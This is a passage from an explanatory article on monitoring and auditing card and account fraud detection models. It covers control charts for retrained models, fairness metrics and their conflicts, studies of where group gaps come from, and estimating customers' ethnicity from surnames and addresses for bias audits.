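The false alarms probably came from the small numbers behind each point. Half of the simulated applicants were fraudulent and half were older, which leaves about 12 legitimate older applicants in every 50 and fewer than one expected false positive. Kruyt found that waiting for the 14th alarm removed almost 80% of the false alarms and only 6% of the true ones, but he chose 14 after seeing the results. A bank with thousands of labels per point should get better results than Kruyt did in 2023. It would still need labels for the applicants it refused, and Kruyt acknowledges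 that a real bank would not have these, although his simulation did.

### A retrained model that penalises one segment

Kruyt had another advantage over a real overseer because he knew which group to watch. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a case in which nobody knows this. They used 500 batches of 1,000 payments, with about 4% of the payments fraudulent. A segment with 30% of the payments, which could be a region or a type of shop, stands in for a protected group and has no connection with fraud.

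The simulated model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, with some random error. A missed fraud costs 1 and a false positive costs 0.1, so blocking has the lower expected cost when the probability is above the threshold of 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.091.

After batch 300, the researchers replaced the model with a retrained one that had wrongly learned to treat the segment as risky. They also lowered all of its scores slightly to keep the block rate unchanged, which has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.091 to about 0.103. Aldridge and Krawciw call this standard practice after a retrain.

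Together, the two changes double the odds of fraud that the model assigns to payments in the segment and cut the odds for all others by about 40%. Without the random error, the new model would score a payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent at 9.6% if it belongs to the segment and 3.1% if it doesn't. The system would block the payment in the first case and let it through in the second.

The false positive rate was 11.2% for everyone before the retrain. Afterwards it was 25.4% in the segment and 5.3% elsewhere. In an average batch, the system went from blocking 32 legitimate payments to blocking 73 in the segment, and from 75 to 36 outside it. The two changes almost cancel out, so even a bank with perfect labels would have seen its overall false positive rate rise only from 11.2% to 11.3%.

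Aldridge and Krawciw charted several statistics, each averaged over the latest 20 batches, with an alarm level three standard deviations from its usual value.

| Statistic | Before | After | Alarm level | First alarm after the fault began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 12.4% | 12.4% | 13.0% | None in 200 batches |
| Fraud loss per payment | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | 0.0258 | None in 200 batches |
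| Total cost of errors per payment | 0.0334 | 0.0346 | 0.0368 | None in 200 batches |
| Ratio of cost to surprise | 0.769 | 0.745 | 0.751 (alarm if lower) | 13 batches |

The total cost of errors hardly moved because the fault mostly shifted false positives from one set of customers to another, and because each false positive counted for only a tenth as much as a missed fraud. If a bank gives false positives a low weight, its chart of total cost will be slow to show that honest customers are being refused.

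### How the ratio works

The last statistic in the table compares what the model's errors cost with how far its estimates were from the truth:

ratio = (sum of the costs of all errors) / (sum of the surprises in all errors)

A false positive has a cost of 0.1 and a surprise of 1.1 times the fraud probability that the model gave. A missed fraud has a cost of 1 and a surprise of 1.1 times the probability that the model gave of the payment being legitimate. The factor of 1.1 is the sum of the two costs. Correct decisions add nothing to the total cost or the total surprise.

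Suppose the old model gave an honest customer's payment a fraud probability of 0.12, and the system blocked it. The cost is 0.1 and the surprise is 0.132, so the ratio of cost to surprise for this error is 0.76. If the new model gives the same payment a probability of 0.215, the customer is no worse off and the cost is still 0.1, but the surprise rises to 0.237 and the ratio falls to 0.42. So a high ratio means that most errors were close calls, and the ratio falls when the model becomes confidently wrong.

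The ratio covers all customers, so nobody has to decide beforehand which ones to watch. After the alarm, a reviewer can calculate it separately for any set of payments. In the simulation, the ratio had fallen from 0.77 to 0.58 in the segment and risen to 0.87 elsewhere, which would show the reviewer where the fault was.

The delay of 13 batches comes from a single run. Over 30 runs, Aldridge and Krawciw found an average delay of 17.9 batches, with false alarms in about 0.4% of the fault-free batches they set aside for checking. A fault two thirds as strong went undetected in 17% of runs and took 65 batches on average to detect in the rest. Raising the alarm level from three standard deviations to four roughly doubled the delay for the original fault, so there wasn't much room to make the chart stricter.

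### Whether a simpler chart would have worked

The block rate stayed flat because the researchers adjusted the scores to keep it flat. Without that adjustment, it would have risen to about 14.6% under their published settings, and their own block rate chart would have raised an alarm after roughly five batches. If banks do adjust the threshold after every retrain, the simulation is a fair warning that this can hide a fault. An easy precaution, when a new model needs a different threshold to block the same number of payments, is to run the old and new models on the same payments and see whose results have changed.

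A plain chart of the segment's false positive rate would have revealed the fault much sooner than the ratio. An average batch contains 300 payments from the segment, about 288 of them legitimate. With a usual rate of 11.2%, one standard deviation is √(0.112 × 0.888 / 288), or 1.86 percentage points, so the upper limit, set at three standard deviations above the usual rate, is 16.8%. At the new rate of 25.4%, the first labelled batch would have had a more than 99.9% chance of exceeding that limit.

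That chart works only if someone has chosen to watch the segment. An overseer might well think to check customers' ages or home regions, but perhaps not people who buy from a certain type of grocer. The ratio is most useful for groups that an overseer might overlook, and a delay of 13 batches is acceptable for them.

Both charts require labels showing which blocked payments were legitimate. Aldridge and Krawciw expect these labels to arrive with chargebacks, some weeks late, and suggest another control to cover the gap. But chargebacks don't label blocked payments, so the bank would have to text its customers or release some of the payments to get the labels.

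Texting customers about blocked payments would probably be enough to detect the fault. If 60% of the honest customers in the segment replied that a blocked payment was theirs, the bank would usually count about 19 such replies per batch before the retrain and about 44 after it. The upper limit is 32, so the first batch after the retrain would still raise an alarm about 97% of the time.

An even simpler option, which needs no labels, is to chart the segment's own block rate. The simulation's settings imply that this rate rose from about 12.5% to 27%. With an upper limit of 18.2% for 300 payments, the chart would almost certainly have raised an alarm on the first batch, the same day. It couldn't show whether the extra blocks were mistakes, since a wave of fraud in the segment would look the same, but a reviewer could find out by calling some of the customers.

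At a bank with a million payments a day, 13 batches take about 19 minutes. Labels take from a few minutes to two months to arrive. The delay therefore depends far more on where the labels come from than on which chart the bank uses.

The simulated bank is also very unusual, because it blocks one payment in eight and about 86% of those are legitimate. The example bank wrongly blocks only 0.2% of legitimate payments, so a fault of the same proportions would raise the segment's false positive rate to about 0.45%. In a batch of 1,000 payments, that is one or two wrongly blocked payments from the segment, too few for any chart to detect the fault. The segment's false positive chart would detect it about half the time with 10,000 payments per batch, and nearly always with 100,000, which is a tenth of the bank's daily volume. The ratio would also need bigger batches, but the simulation can't show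 how much bigger.

The simulated fault appeared all at once, and Aldridge and Krawciw did not test the ratio on one that grew slowly. They also point out that their method measures departure from the model the bank originally approved, so a model that was unfair from the start would pass as stable.

### Watching many segments at once

Charts for single segments work well, but keeping one for every possible segment would produce too many false alarms. With 200 charts, each plotting one point a day and giving one false alarm per 370 points on average, a bank should expect a false alarm about every two days. Splitting customers by region, age and type of shop together could produce 1,000 segments and nearly three false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

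Checking one group every day also makes a false alarm more likely, because an ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of one each time the bank runs it. When Kruyt repeated such a test as new data arrived, it eventually showed bias in almost half of the runs that had none.

One remedy is to widen the limits to four standard deviations, so that 200 charts would produce a false alarm about once in eleven weeks. The upper limit for the simulated segment would rise from 16.8% to 18.6%, and the rate in the first labelled batch would still exceed it more than 99% of the time. Wider limits would make faults harder to detect in small segments. A segment with 2% of payments has 19 legitimate payments in a batch of 1,000, so the bank would have to combine about 15 batches to see the same fault as clearly.

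Alternatively, the bank could keep the narrower limits and act only when a segment exceeds the same limit two days in a row. If the days were independent, chance alone would cause this less than once in three years across all 200 charts. They aren't quite independent, because a fraud wave can last a week, but the rule delays action by only one day and should remove most of the false alarms. Kruyt's rule of waiting for the 14th alarm uses the same idea.

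Segments also overlap. A fault that affects students will probably show up in the charts for young customers, university towns and cheap online shops. A reviewer who sees three alarms should look for a shared cause before concluding there are three faults.

The ratio avoids most of this problem because it is a single chart. The problem returns when the reviewer searches for the segment responsible for an alarm, since a few of the 200 segments will have a low ratio by chance. The bank can test a suspected segment on payments from the following days, which were not used to identify it.

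### Fraudsters who adapt to the threshold

Thieves react to the system while the bank is measuring it. A thief whose €400 purchase fails can try €300 and then €200, and learn roughly where the threshold is from the first purchase that succeeds. Aldridge and Krawciw say that fraud rings adapt within days to weeks, but give no measurements. The speed must vary a good deal, though it is hard to doubt that the rings do adapt.

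When thieves learn to stay under the threshold, the number of blocks falls, which can look like an improvement. If the system blocks 500 frauds a day instead of 700, total blocks fall to 2,498. Fewer customers complain, and the missed frauds won't appear in the chargebacks for weeks. But 2,498 is below the lower control limit of 2,542, so a bank that takes low alarms as seriously as high ones would investigate the same day.

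Adaptation can also keep the ratio from revealing a fault. A missed fraud adds nearly as much to the sum of costs as to the sum of surprises, so a rise in missed fraud pulls the ratio upward. Suppose thieves got 10% more fraud past the simulated system just as the retrained model began to penalise the segment. By the formula above, the ratio would be about 0.756, which is too high to trigger its alarm, instead of 0.745, which would trigger it. The fraud loss chart would raise an alarm instead, at 0.0262 against a limit of 0.0258. Staff would then look for thieves and probably lower the threshold, which would block even more honest customers in the segment.

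Aldridge and Krawciw suggest watching a signal that thieves can't work out from seeing which payments are refused, such as how far a payment lies from the data on which the bank approved the model. When the signal shows that a payment is too unlike that data, the system would hold it for a person to review. An online shop can wait an hour before shipping a parcel, but holding a payment at a till amounts to refusing it. The bank would have to approve the payment and investigate afterwards, or accept another false positive.

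They also advise banks to recalculate alarm levels often, because what was normal last quarter may not be normal now. That helps with real changes in the data, but it lets slow faults go undetected. Suppose a fault adds 0.002 percentage points to the block rate every week, and the bank resets the centre of its chart each week to the average of the previous four. The rate is never more than about 0.005 points above the centre, well inside a limit of 0.016. After a year it has risen from 0.27% to 0.374%, an increase of nearly 40%, and any alarms along the way were due to chance. A second chart, with limits fixed when the bank approved the model, would show the rise within about two months.

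## A bias audit of card fraud models

A bias audit compares error rates between groups of customers, so it can reveal that a model has treated one group worse ever since the bank approved it. Control charts cannot reveal this because they only detect change. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) describe their work as the first bias audit of models that detect fraudulent transactions.

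Five of the seven authors work for Featurespace, a company that sells fraud detection software, and the other two are at the universities of Cambridge and Warwick. The team's results show how much a verdict on bias depends on the choice of metric, but not how Featurespace's products or any bank's system treats real customers, because the audit used new models trained on public, synthetic data.

### The metrics and the harms they measure

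For most of the metrics, the researchers calculate a rate separately for men and women and take the difference:

gap = |rate for men − rate for women|

A gap of zero means the rates are equal. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the result is the same whichever gender is worse off.

A fraud system can harm customers by failing to stop thieves or by refusing the customers' own payments. Kamalaruban and colleagues group the metrics by these two harms.

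| Harm | Metric | What it compares between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud | Recall parity | Blocked frauds / all frauds |
| Missed fraud | Recall parity by value | Value of blocked frauds / value of all frauds |
| Missed fraud | Negative predictive value parity | Approved legitimate payments / all approved payments |
| Wrongful blocks | False positive rate parity | Blocked legitimate payments / all legitimate payments |
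| Wrongful blocks | Precision parity | Blocked frauds / all blocked payments |
| Both | Demographic parity | Blocked payments / all attempted payments |
| Both | Equalised odds | Recall gap + false positive rate gap |

Recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by the number of frauds or by their value. Suppose men and women each suffer ten frauds totalling €500, and the system catches seven in each group. By number, recall is 70% for both. But suppose the men's frauds are all €50, while the women's are seven of €20 and three of €120, and the system misses the three large ones. It then stops €350 of the men's fraud and €140 of the women's, so recall by value is 70% for men and 28% for women.

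Demographic parity compares block rates, so it is the only metric in the table that a bank can check on the same day. But it counts a stopped theft the same as a refused legitimate payment. If thieves steal more card numbers from women, even a perfect system will block more payments on women's cards.

The equalised odds metric adds the gap in recall between groups to the gap in false positive rates. False positive rates are so low in card fraud that the recall gap almost always dominates the sum. Suppose recall is 70% for men and 68% for women, and the false positive rates are 0.20% and 0.25%. The metric is 0.02 + 0.0005, or 0.0205. If the system then started blocking twice as many of the women's legitimate payments, the metric would rise only to 0.023.

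### Normalising small gaps

The false positive rates of 0.20% and 0.25% give a gap of 0.0005, which looks negligible. But a legitimate payment is 25% more likely to fail if a woman makes it. To show this, Kamalaruban and colleagues divide each gap by the larger of the two rates:

normalised gap = |rate for men − rate for women| / the larger rate

Here the ratio is 0.0005 / 0.0025, or 0.20. It ranges from 0, when the rates are equal, to 1, when one of them is zero.

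Normalisation can also make a trivial difference look serious. If men and women each make 500,000 legitimate payments, false positive rates of 0.20% and 0.25% mean 1,000 and 1,250 wrongful blocks. Rates of 0.0008% and 0.0010% have the same normalised gap of 0.20, but mean only four and five wrongful blocks. A bank should therefore report both the absolute and the normalised gap, as *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) does when comparing credit default predictions across income groups.

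Normalisation also doesn't help with a rate close to 100%. In the example bank, 99.97% of approved payments are legitimate. If the figure for another group were 99.94%, its approved payments would contain twice as much fraud, yet the gap would be 0.0003 both before and after normalisation. If the bank compared the fraudulent shares instead, 0.03% and 0.06%, the normalised gap would be 0.50. The audit found a very low gap in negative predictive value, but it would have found one even if the models had left one gender much less protected.

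Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend evaluating results by customer as well as by payment, for example over each cardholder's last 100 transactions. If blocks were independent, 18% of men with 100 legitimate payments would have at least one wrongful block at a rate of 0.20%, and 22% of women would at 0.25%. Blocks are not independent, because the same unusual habits can trigger the system repeatedly. A rate of 0.20% could mean one wrongful block each for many customers or a dozen each for a few, who would be much worse off.

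### What the audit found

The researchers trained LightGBM models, which combine many decision trees, on two sets of simulated payments. Sparkov covers 1,000 cardholders over two years, and IBMCard covers 2,000 US cardholders over several decades. In the test data, 0.39% of the Sparkov payments and 0.12% of the IBMCard payments were fraudulent. Both datasets record gender and label every payment, including those a model would block, so the researchers avoided the missing labels that a bank faces. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

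The main comparison used one threshold for everybody, set at the point where the model raised five false alarms for each fraud it caught (a precision of one in six, or 17%). Any gap above 0.05 counted as significant bias.

At this threshold, the models protected men and women from fraud about equally, with recall gaps below 0.05 both before and after normalisation. The gaps in precision and false positive rates were below 0.05 before normalisation and above it afterwards. The pattern was the same in both datasets.

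On Sparkov, the raw gap in false positive rates between genders could not have exceeded 0.05. Neither gender had more than six false alarms per caught fraud, so even if the model had caught every fraud, it would have blocked at most about 2.4% of either gender's legitimate payments. Two rates that low cannot differ by five percentage points, so any model with so few false alarms per caught fraud would have passed the test.

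The gender difference is clearest in the number of false alarms per caught fraud. On Sparkov, the difference was 1.68, or 0.29 after normalisation, which implies about 5.8 false alarms per caught fraud for one gender and 4.1 for the other. Precision was therefore about 15% and 20%, a raw gap of about 0.049, so the model passed by a tenth of a percentage point. On IBMCard, the difference was 1.29, or 0.225 after normalisation, which implies precision of about 15% and 18%.

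The researchers also tried a separate threshold for each gender, chosen so that both had the same number of false alarms per caught fraud. When that number was five, IBMCard showed a significant normalised gap in recall, which it had not shown with a single threshold. This is expected, because the gender that had 5.7 false alarms per caught fraud under the single threshold needs a stricter one to get down to five. The model then catches less of that gender's fraud. The other gender can have a looser threshold, so the model catches more. The inequality existed under both approaches, and the choice of threshold determined whether it appeared as wrongful blocks or as missed fraud.

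### What the 0.05 cut-off means

Kamalaruban and colleagues took the cut-off of 0.05 from earlier fairness research and say that it may need to vary with the context. It is unrelated to the 5% level in statistical tests. A significance test measures how easily chance could produce a difference, which depends on the amount of data. A normalised gap of 0.20 could easily be due to chance if it comes from 20 wrongful blocks in one group and 25 in the other, but chance is a very unlikely explanation if the counts are 2,000 and 2,500.

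The gap of 0.29 on Sparkov varied by only about 0.004 across the ten training runs, so retraining would not change the result. But every run used the same test payments from the same 924 cards, and a different set of cardholders might give a different one.

A real test also needs a tolerance, because with enough payments even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a group's rate differs from a reference rate by more than a chosen amount, 0.01 in its example. The test flags young African-American men in data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants. A bank could do the same with card payments, but would need a much smaller tolerance for false positive rates, since 0.01 is five times the example bank's overall rate.

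### Removing gender from the inputs

Removing the customer's gender from the model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, barely helped in tests by Kamalaruban and colleagues. The normalised gap in false alarms per caught fraud fell from 0.291 to 0.277 on Sparkov and from 0.225 to 0.217 on IBMCard, so about 95% of the gap remained.

Other inputs may have acted as proxies for gender. The models also used the shop, the type of shop, the amount, the time and the cardholder's spending patterns. If women and men tend to use different shops, a model can learn from the shop much of what it would have learned from the gender field.

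But the audit did not test for proxies, and a gap can persist without them. One gender's ordinary purchases may look more like the simulated frauds. If thieves mostly make large online purchases at night, customers who do the same will have more purchases wrongly blocked, even if the model cannot infer their gender. A bank could remove a proxy, but in this case it would need better information to tell honest night-time purchases from thefts.

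### The lack of audits on real card payments

No later published audit seems to have compared error rates between groups on real card payments. The closest is a check in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026), which uses IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online transactions. The paper estimates the racial and ethnic make-up of each billing area from census data, then tests whether the model's ten most important inputs affected scores differently across areas. None of the 30 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

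The check does not count wrongful blocks, so it leaves the main question open. A model could rely equally on how fast customers make purchases in every neighbourhood and still block more honest people where families share a card and buy things in quick succession. The framework advises institutions to repeat the analysis on their own data.

Technical difficulty only partly explains the gap in the literature. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that measures racial and ethnic differences in the treatment of users even when few users have stated their race, although such estimates introduce their own errors. Banks also have little reason to publish a result that might embarrass them.

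### Why the metrics conflict

When fraud is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy all the conditions at once. This follows from the definitions of the rates. Take a group that makes N payments, with base rate p, recall r and precision q.

1. The group has pN frauds, and the system blocks rpN of them.
2. Those frauds are a share q of all its blocks, so the total number of blocks is rpN / q.
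3. The rest of the blocks are false positives, and there are rpN × (1 − q) / q of them.
4. The group has (1 − p)N legitimate payments. Dividing the false positives by this number gives:

false positive rate = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to explain gaps between groups. The paper credits it to Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending.

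Suppose two groups each make a million payments, and the system has 25% precision and 70% recall in both. The base rate of fraud is 0.1% in group A and 0.3% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Frauds blocked | 700 | 2,100 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| All legitimate payments | 999,000 | 997,000 |
| False positive rate | 0.21% | 0.63% |

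The system blocks honest customers in group B three times as often as those in the other group, although it catches the same share of fraud in both groups and its blocks are equally likely to be correct. An auditor who checked only recall and precision would pass the system and miss the normalised gap of 0.67 in false positive rates.

To lower group B's false positive rate to 0.21%, the bank has to give up either equal precision or equal recall. If precision stays at 25%, the system can block only about 700 of group B's 3,000 frauds, a recall of 23%. If recall stays at 70%, precision in group B has to double to 50%, which would take a better model or better data. A perfect system would avoid the conflict because it would have no false positives in either group.

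The identity also helps narrow down the cause of the gap on Sparkov. Base rates there were almost equal for men and women, with a normalised gap of 0.024, and recall differed by less than 5%. The 41% difference in false alarms per caught fraud must therefore come almost entirely from the false positive rates, whose normalised gap works out at about 0.24 to 0.34. Different amounts of fraud cannot explain a gap of that size, so the model must have been worse at recognising one gender's legitimate payments.

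### Which gap a bank should try to close

In hiring, the favourable decision is clear because every applicant wants the job. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that fraud detection is different, because a block can protect the cardholder or inconvenience her. People can therefore disagree about which metric should come first, even when they agree on the facts.

The case for equalising wrongful blocks across groups is that an honest customer's chance of being refused should not depend on how many thieves target people like her. A group's base rate of card fraud mostly measures how often its members are victims, so if a heavily targeted group also has a high false positive rate, its members face more refusals as well as more thefts. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, where they say that more fraud from one continent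 may not be enough to justify flagging more of its transactions. A wrongful block can also be a heavy burden, and it does more harm at a pharmacy than at a jeweller's.

The usual reply is that the extra blocks partly benefit the group itself. If the bank raises group B's threshold to cut its false positive rate to 0.21%, the customers whom thieves target most will get the least protection. Customers whose card numbers have been stolen may well prefer a few unnecessary text messages to weaker protection.

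Equal recall means that the system catches the same share of fraud in each group of customers. Its importance depends on who pays for missed fraud. If the bank refunds the money quickly, a missed fraud causes the customer some worry and takes some of her time, while a wrongful block can leave her unable to buy food or a train ticket. If the customer bears the loss, equal recall matters much more, and the bank should also compare the share of stolen money that the system catches in each group. Because legitimate payments vastly outnumber frauds, in an ordinary year far more customers will notice a difference between groups in wrongful blocks than in fraud protection.

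The third position is to use the same threshold for everyone and accept any gaps that result. Two payments that are equally likely to be fraudulent are then treated the same, whoever made them. Suppose the bank instead blocked women's payments above a score of 0.95 and men's above 0.90. A man's payment with a score of 0.92 would be refused because he is a man, which many people would consider plain discrimination and the law may forbid. Separate thresholds also make the system somewhat less accurate, since the bank would approve riskier payments from one group while refusing safer ones from the other.

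This argument assumes that a given score means the same risk of fraud for everybody. A bank can check this by taking payments that scored between 0.90 and 0.95 and comparing the share of men's and women's payments that turned out to be fraud. If 60% of the men's were fraudulent and only 40% of the women's, the system would be refusing women's payments at a lower risk than men's, and a single threshold would not be equal treatment. For payments above the threshold, this comparison requires labels from released payments or customers' replies.

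Even if the scores pass the check, false positive rates can differ between groups, because one group may have more honest payments that look risky. A reasonable default for the bank would be to keep one threshold for all groups, use the gap in false positive rates as the main warning sign, and report recall next to it. If the gap is large, staff should look for its cause before they change any thresholds, since the best remedy depends on the cause.

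### Where the gaps come from

The best evidence on causes comes from researchers at Feedzai, another fraud software company, who studied applications to open bank accounts. About 1% of these applications are fraudulent, a far higher rate than for card payments, and a wrongful refusal denies someone an account rather than one purchase. The effects are probably in the same direction for cards, but their size may differ.

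*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six sets of a million synthetic applications modelled on those a real bank received over eight months. In the basic version, the 23% of applicants who are over 50 have a fraud rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.9% for younger applicants. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters pretend to be older because banks give older customers more credit.

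The audit covered 100 LightGBM models, each with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate applicants overall. The models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag honest older applicants as honest younger ones. Given the group sizes, they flagged roughly 11% of honest older applicants and 3% of honest younger ones. Under the identity relating the false positive rate to the fraud rate, precision and recall, a doubled fraud rate would only double the false positive rate if precision and recall were equal across the two groups. The models must therefore also have had lower precision or higher recall for older applicants.

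Two other versions of the data change both the fraud rates and the group sizes, so neither isolates a single cause. When both age groups had the same fraud rate, many models became fairer, even though only 10% of applicants were in the older group. When the groups were the same size but one had almost five times the other's fraud rate, fairness was about the same as in the basic version. The researchers had expected the larger difference in fraud rates to have more effect.

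Pombal and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on over 500,000 real applications to a European bank. They assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, and chose how membership was related to fraud. For each setting they created ten versions of the data and trained six types of model, with and without access to each applicant's group.

| What differed between the groups | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Frauds missed |
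|---|---|---|
| Size only, up to 99% against 1% | Equal on average, but erratic | Equal on average, but erratic |
| More fraud in group A | More in A | Fewer in A |
| Fraud harder to recognise in group A | More in A | More in A |

Group size alone did not make the models unfair on average. But when the groups were very unequal in size, a model could be fair on one version of the data and clearly unfair to either group on the next. An auditor who tests a small group only once may therefore find a gap that is due to chance or miss a real one.

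When group A had two or four times as much fraud, the models flagged more honest people in A but missed less of its fraud, so which group was worse off depended on the metric.

The last row of the table covers separability, or how easily a model can tell fraudulent applications from legitimate ones. Both groups had the same fraud rate, but the researchers added two inputs that made fraud easier to recognise in group B. As a result, honest applicants were more likely to be refused in group A than in group B, and fraudsters were more likely to succeed. A trade-off between protection and convenience can't justify such a system, because group A's customers get less of both.

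Wrong labels can also create gaps between groups. When Pombal and colleagues relabelled honest applicants in group A as fraudulent until the group's apparent fraud rate doubled, the models flagged more of its honest applicants. A bank that counts every blocked payment as fraud risks introducing the same kind of labelling error. If its system wrongly blocks more payments from one group, the next model trained on those labels overestimates that group's risk and blocks even more.

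### What corrections do and what they cost

In one of Pombal and colleagues' settings, the groups differed only in their amount of fraud. Either removing the group from the inputs or equalising the groups' fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the error rates. In another setting, fraud was harder to recognise in group A. There, removing the group from the inputs widened the gap in wrongful flags, and equalising the fraud rates didn't help because they were already equal.

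The second result probably arose because group data helped the model ignore misleading signals. Suppose a purchase at 3 a.m. is a good sign of fraud for most customers but not for night-shift nurses. A model trained on data that identifies the nurses can learn to disregard the hour for them. Without that information, it applies the general pattern to everyone and blocks the nurses' purchases.

Removing group membership probably worked so well in the first setting because the groups were invented. Membership depended only on whether the application was fraudulent, so the model could not infer it from shops or spending habits. Real groups differ in many ways, which may be why the same remedy had almost no effect in the Featurespace audit.

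Corrections can be expensive. Jesus and colleagues say that losing a few percentage points of predictive performance often means millions in fraud losses. In the example bank, with a million payments and 1,000 frauds a day, losing one percentage point of recall means missing ten more frauds a day. At the European average of €76 per fraud, that is about €277,000 a year, so losing four points would cost over €1 million.

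The cost looks more modest when compared with the number of customers helped. Suppose half of the bank's payments come from a group with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and the bank raises that group's threshold so that the rate falls to 0.1% and recall falls from 70% to 60%. Per million payments, the bank refuses about 500 fewer honest payments and misses 50 more frauds, worth €3,800 in total, or €7.60 for each refusal avoided. Many banks might accept that price, since a refused customer may take their business elsewhere, but they would still have to justify treating the groups differently.

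A better model could reduce the gap without such a trade-off. Cimpean and colleagues used simulated card payments to train a system for both fairness and fraud detection, grouping customers by continent. They report only a minor loss in performance. Their simulator draws on real data, but nobody seems to have shown the same result in a working card system.

### How a stricter threshold can widen the ratio

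A bank that wants fewer wrongful blocks without treating groups differently can raise the threshold for everyone. This lowers the false positive rate in every group, but it can make the rates less equal in relative terms.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows this with census data on 30,162 Americans. Pollanen chose 15 characteristics, such as self-employment, long working hours and a high income, and flagged anyone who had at least a certain number of them. The data contain no fraud, and he treated everybody as innocent, so every flag was a false alert.

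Pollanen compared the group with the most matching characteristics, Asian and Pacific Islander men, to the group with the fewest, Black women. With a threshold of three characteristics, he flagged 69.6% of the men and 16.9% of the women, a ratio of 4.1. With a threshold of seven, he flagged 7.7% of the men and about 0.1% of the women, a ratio of 107.1.

The figure of 107 is shaky because 0.1% of the 1,399 Black women is one person. When the threshold was six, nine women exceeded it and the ratio was 30.3, which is better evidence of the same trend.

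Raising the score threshold for blocking payments can increase the ratio between two groups' false positive rates because of the shape of the score distribution. Suppose honest customers' fraud scores follow the same bell curve in two groups, except that group B's average is half a standard deviation higher than group A's. A threshold two standard deviations above A's average blocks 2.3% of honest payments in A and 6.7% in B, a ratio of 2.9. At three standard deviations, it blocks 0.13% in A and 0.62% in B, and the ratio rises to 4.6. The same difference in averages has a larger relative effect on the share of payments blocked when the threshold is farther out on the curve.

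Pollanen's model assumes a single threshold for everyone, and he is right that adjusting it cannot remove such a disparity. Separate thresholds could remove it, with the drawbacks described above. Card fraud scores also don't necessarily follow a bell curve or behave like a count of characteristics, so a stricter threshold may reduce the ratio at some banks.

The raw and normalised gaps can therefore move in opposite directions. In the bell curve example, the stricter threshold cuts the raw gap from 4.4 percentage points to 0.5 but raises the normalised gap from 0.66 to 0.78. A bank that watched only the normalised gap would conclude that group B had become worse off, even though the system was wrongly blocking less than a tenth as many of group B's payments as before.

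## Comparing groups when the bank does not record them

Kamalaruban and colleagues could compare men with women because their simulated data recorded each cardholder's gender. A real bank knows its customers' ages and often their sex, but seldom their ethnicity or religion. In the United States, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), card companies may not ask applicants their race except in a voluntary question. An auditor there who wants to compare ethnic groups usually has to use a group proxy, an estimate of each customer's group from other data.

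### Estimating a group from a surname and an address

The usual American proxy is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group and the share of each group that lives in a given area.

probability of a group = (share of the surname in the group × share of the group living in the area) / (the same product, added up over all groups)

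Suppose 40% of people with a customer's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 members of group B live in her postal area, compared with 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. Multiplying each group's surname share by its postal rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

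The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this assumption often fails, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. US regulators have still relied on BISG, including to support a $98 million fine against the car lender Ally in 2013. Critics questioned whether such estimates could justify a penalty.

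### From probabilities to a false positive measure

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* describes how LinkedIn applies BISG to its US members. About 6% of them stated their race in a voluntary survey, and LinkedIn combines those answers with BISG estimates for everyone else. It first replaces about 5% of the answers with a different category chosen at random, so that nobody can be certain that any particular answer is true.

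LinkedIn never assigns a member to a single group. Each person counts towards every group in proportion to the probability of belonging to it:

group's rate = (sum of the probabilities of everyone wrongly flagged) / (sum of the probabilities of everyone)

If a bank wrongly blocked the customer with a 67% probability of being in group B, the error would add 0.67 to group B's numerator and 0.33 to group A's.

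LinkedIn calls the result a false positive rate, but divides by everyone in the group instead of only the legitimate cases. This hardly matters when one payment in a thousand is fraudulent. In a million payments, 1,998 wrongful blocks would be 0.1998% of all payments and 0.2% of legitimate ones. It matters much more where fraud is common. Suppose a system wrongly flags 5% of legitimate cases in two groups, and fraud makes up 10% of cases in one and 40% in the other. LinkedIn's measure would be 4.5% for the first group and 3.0% for the second, even though their false positive rates are equal. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) avoids the problem by comparing only people with the same true label.

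### Keeping the data encrypted

At LinkedIn, the testers hold the group probabilities, and the product team holds the system's decisions and their outcomes. Neither team sees the other's data about any identifiable person.

1. Each team encrypts its member numbers with its own key, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of the keys makes no difference, so the same member ends up with the same code in both tables. The testers match the tables on these codes and then delete them.
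2. The product team encrypts its results, such as a 1 for each wrongful flag and a 0 for everything else. The encryption allows the testers to add these values and multiply them by known numbers without reading them.
3. The testers multiply each encrypted value by the group probability and add up the products. They do the same with an encrypted 1 for each person to get the denominator.
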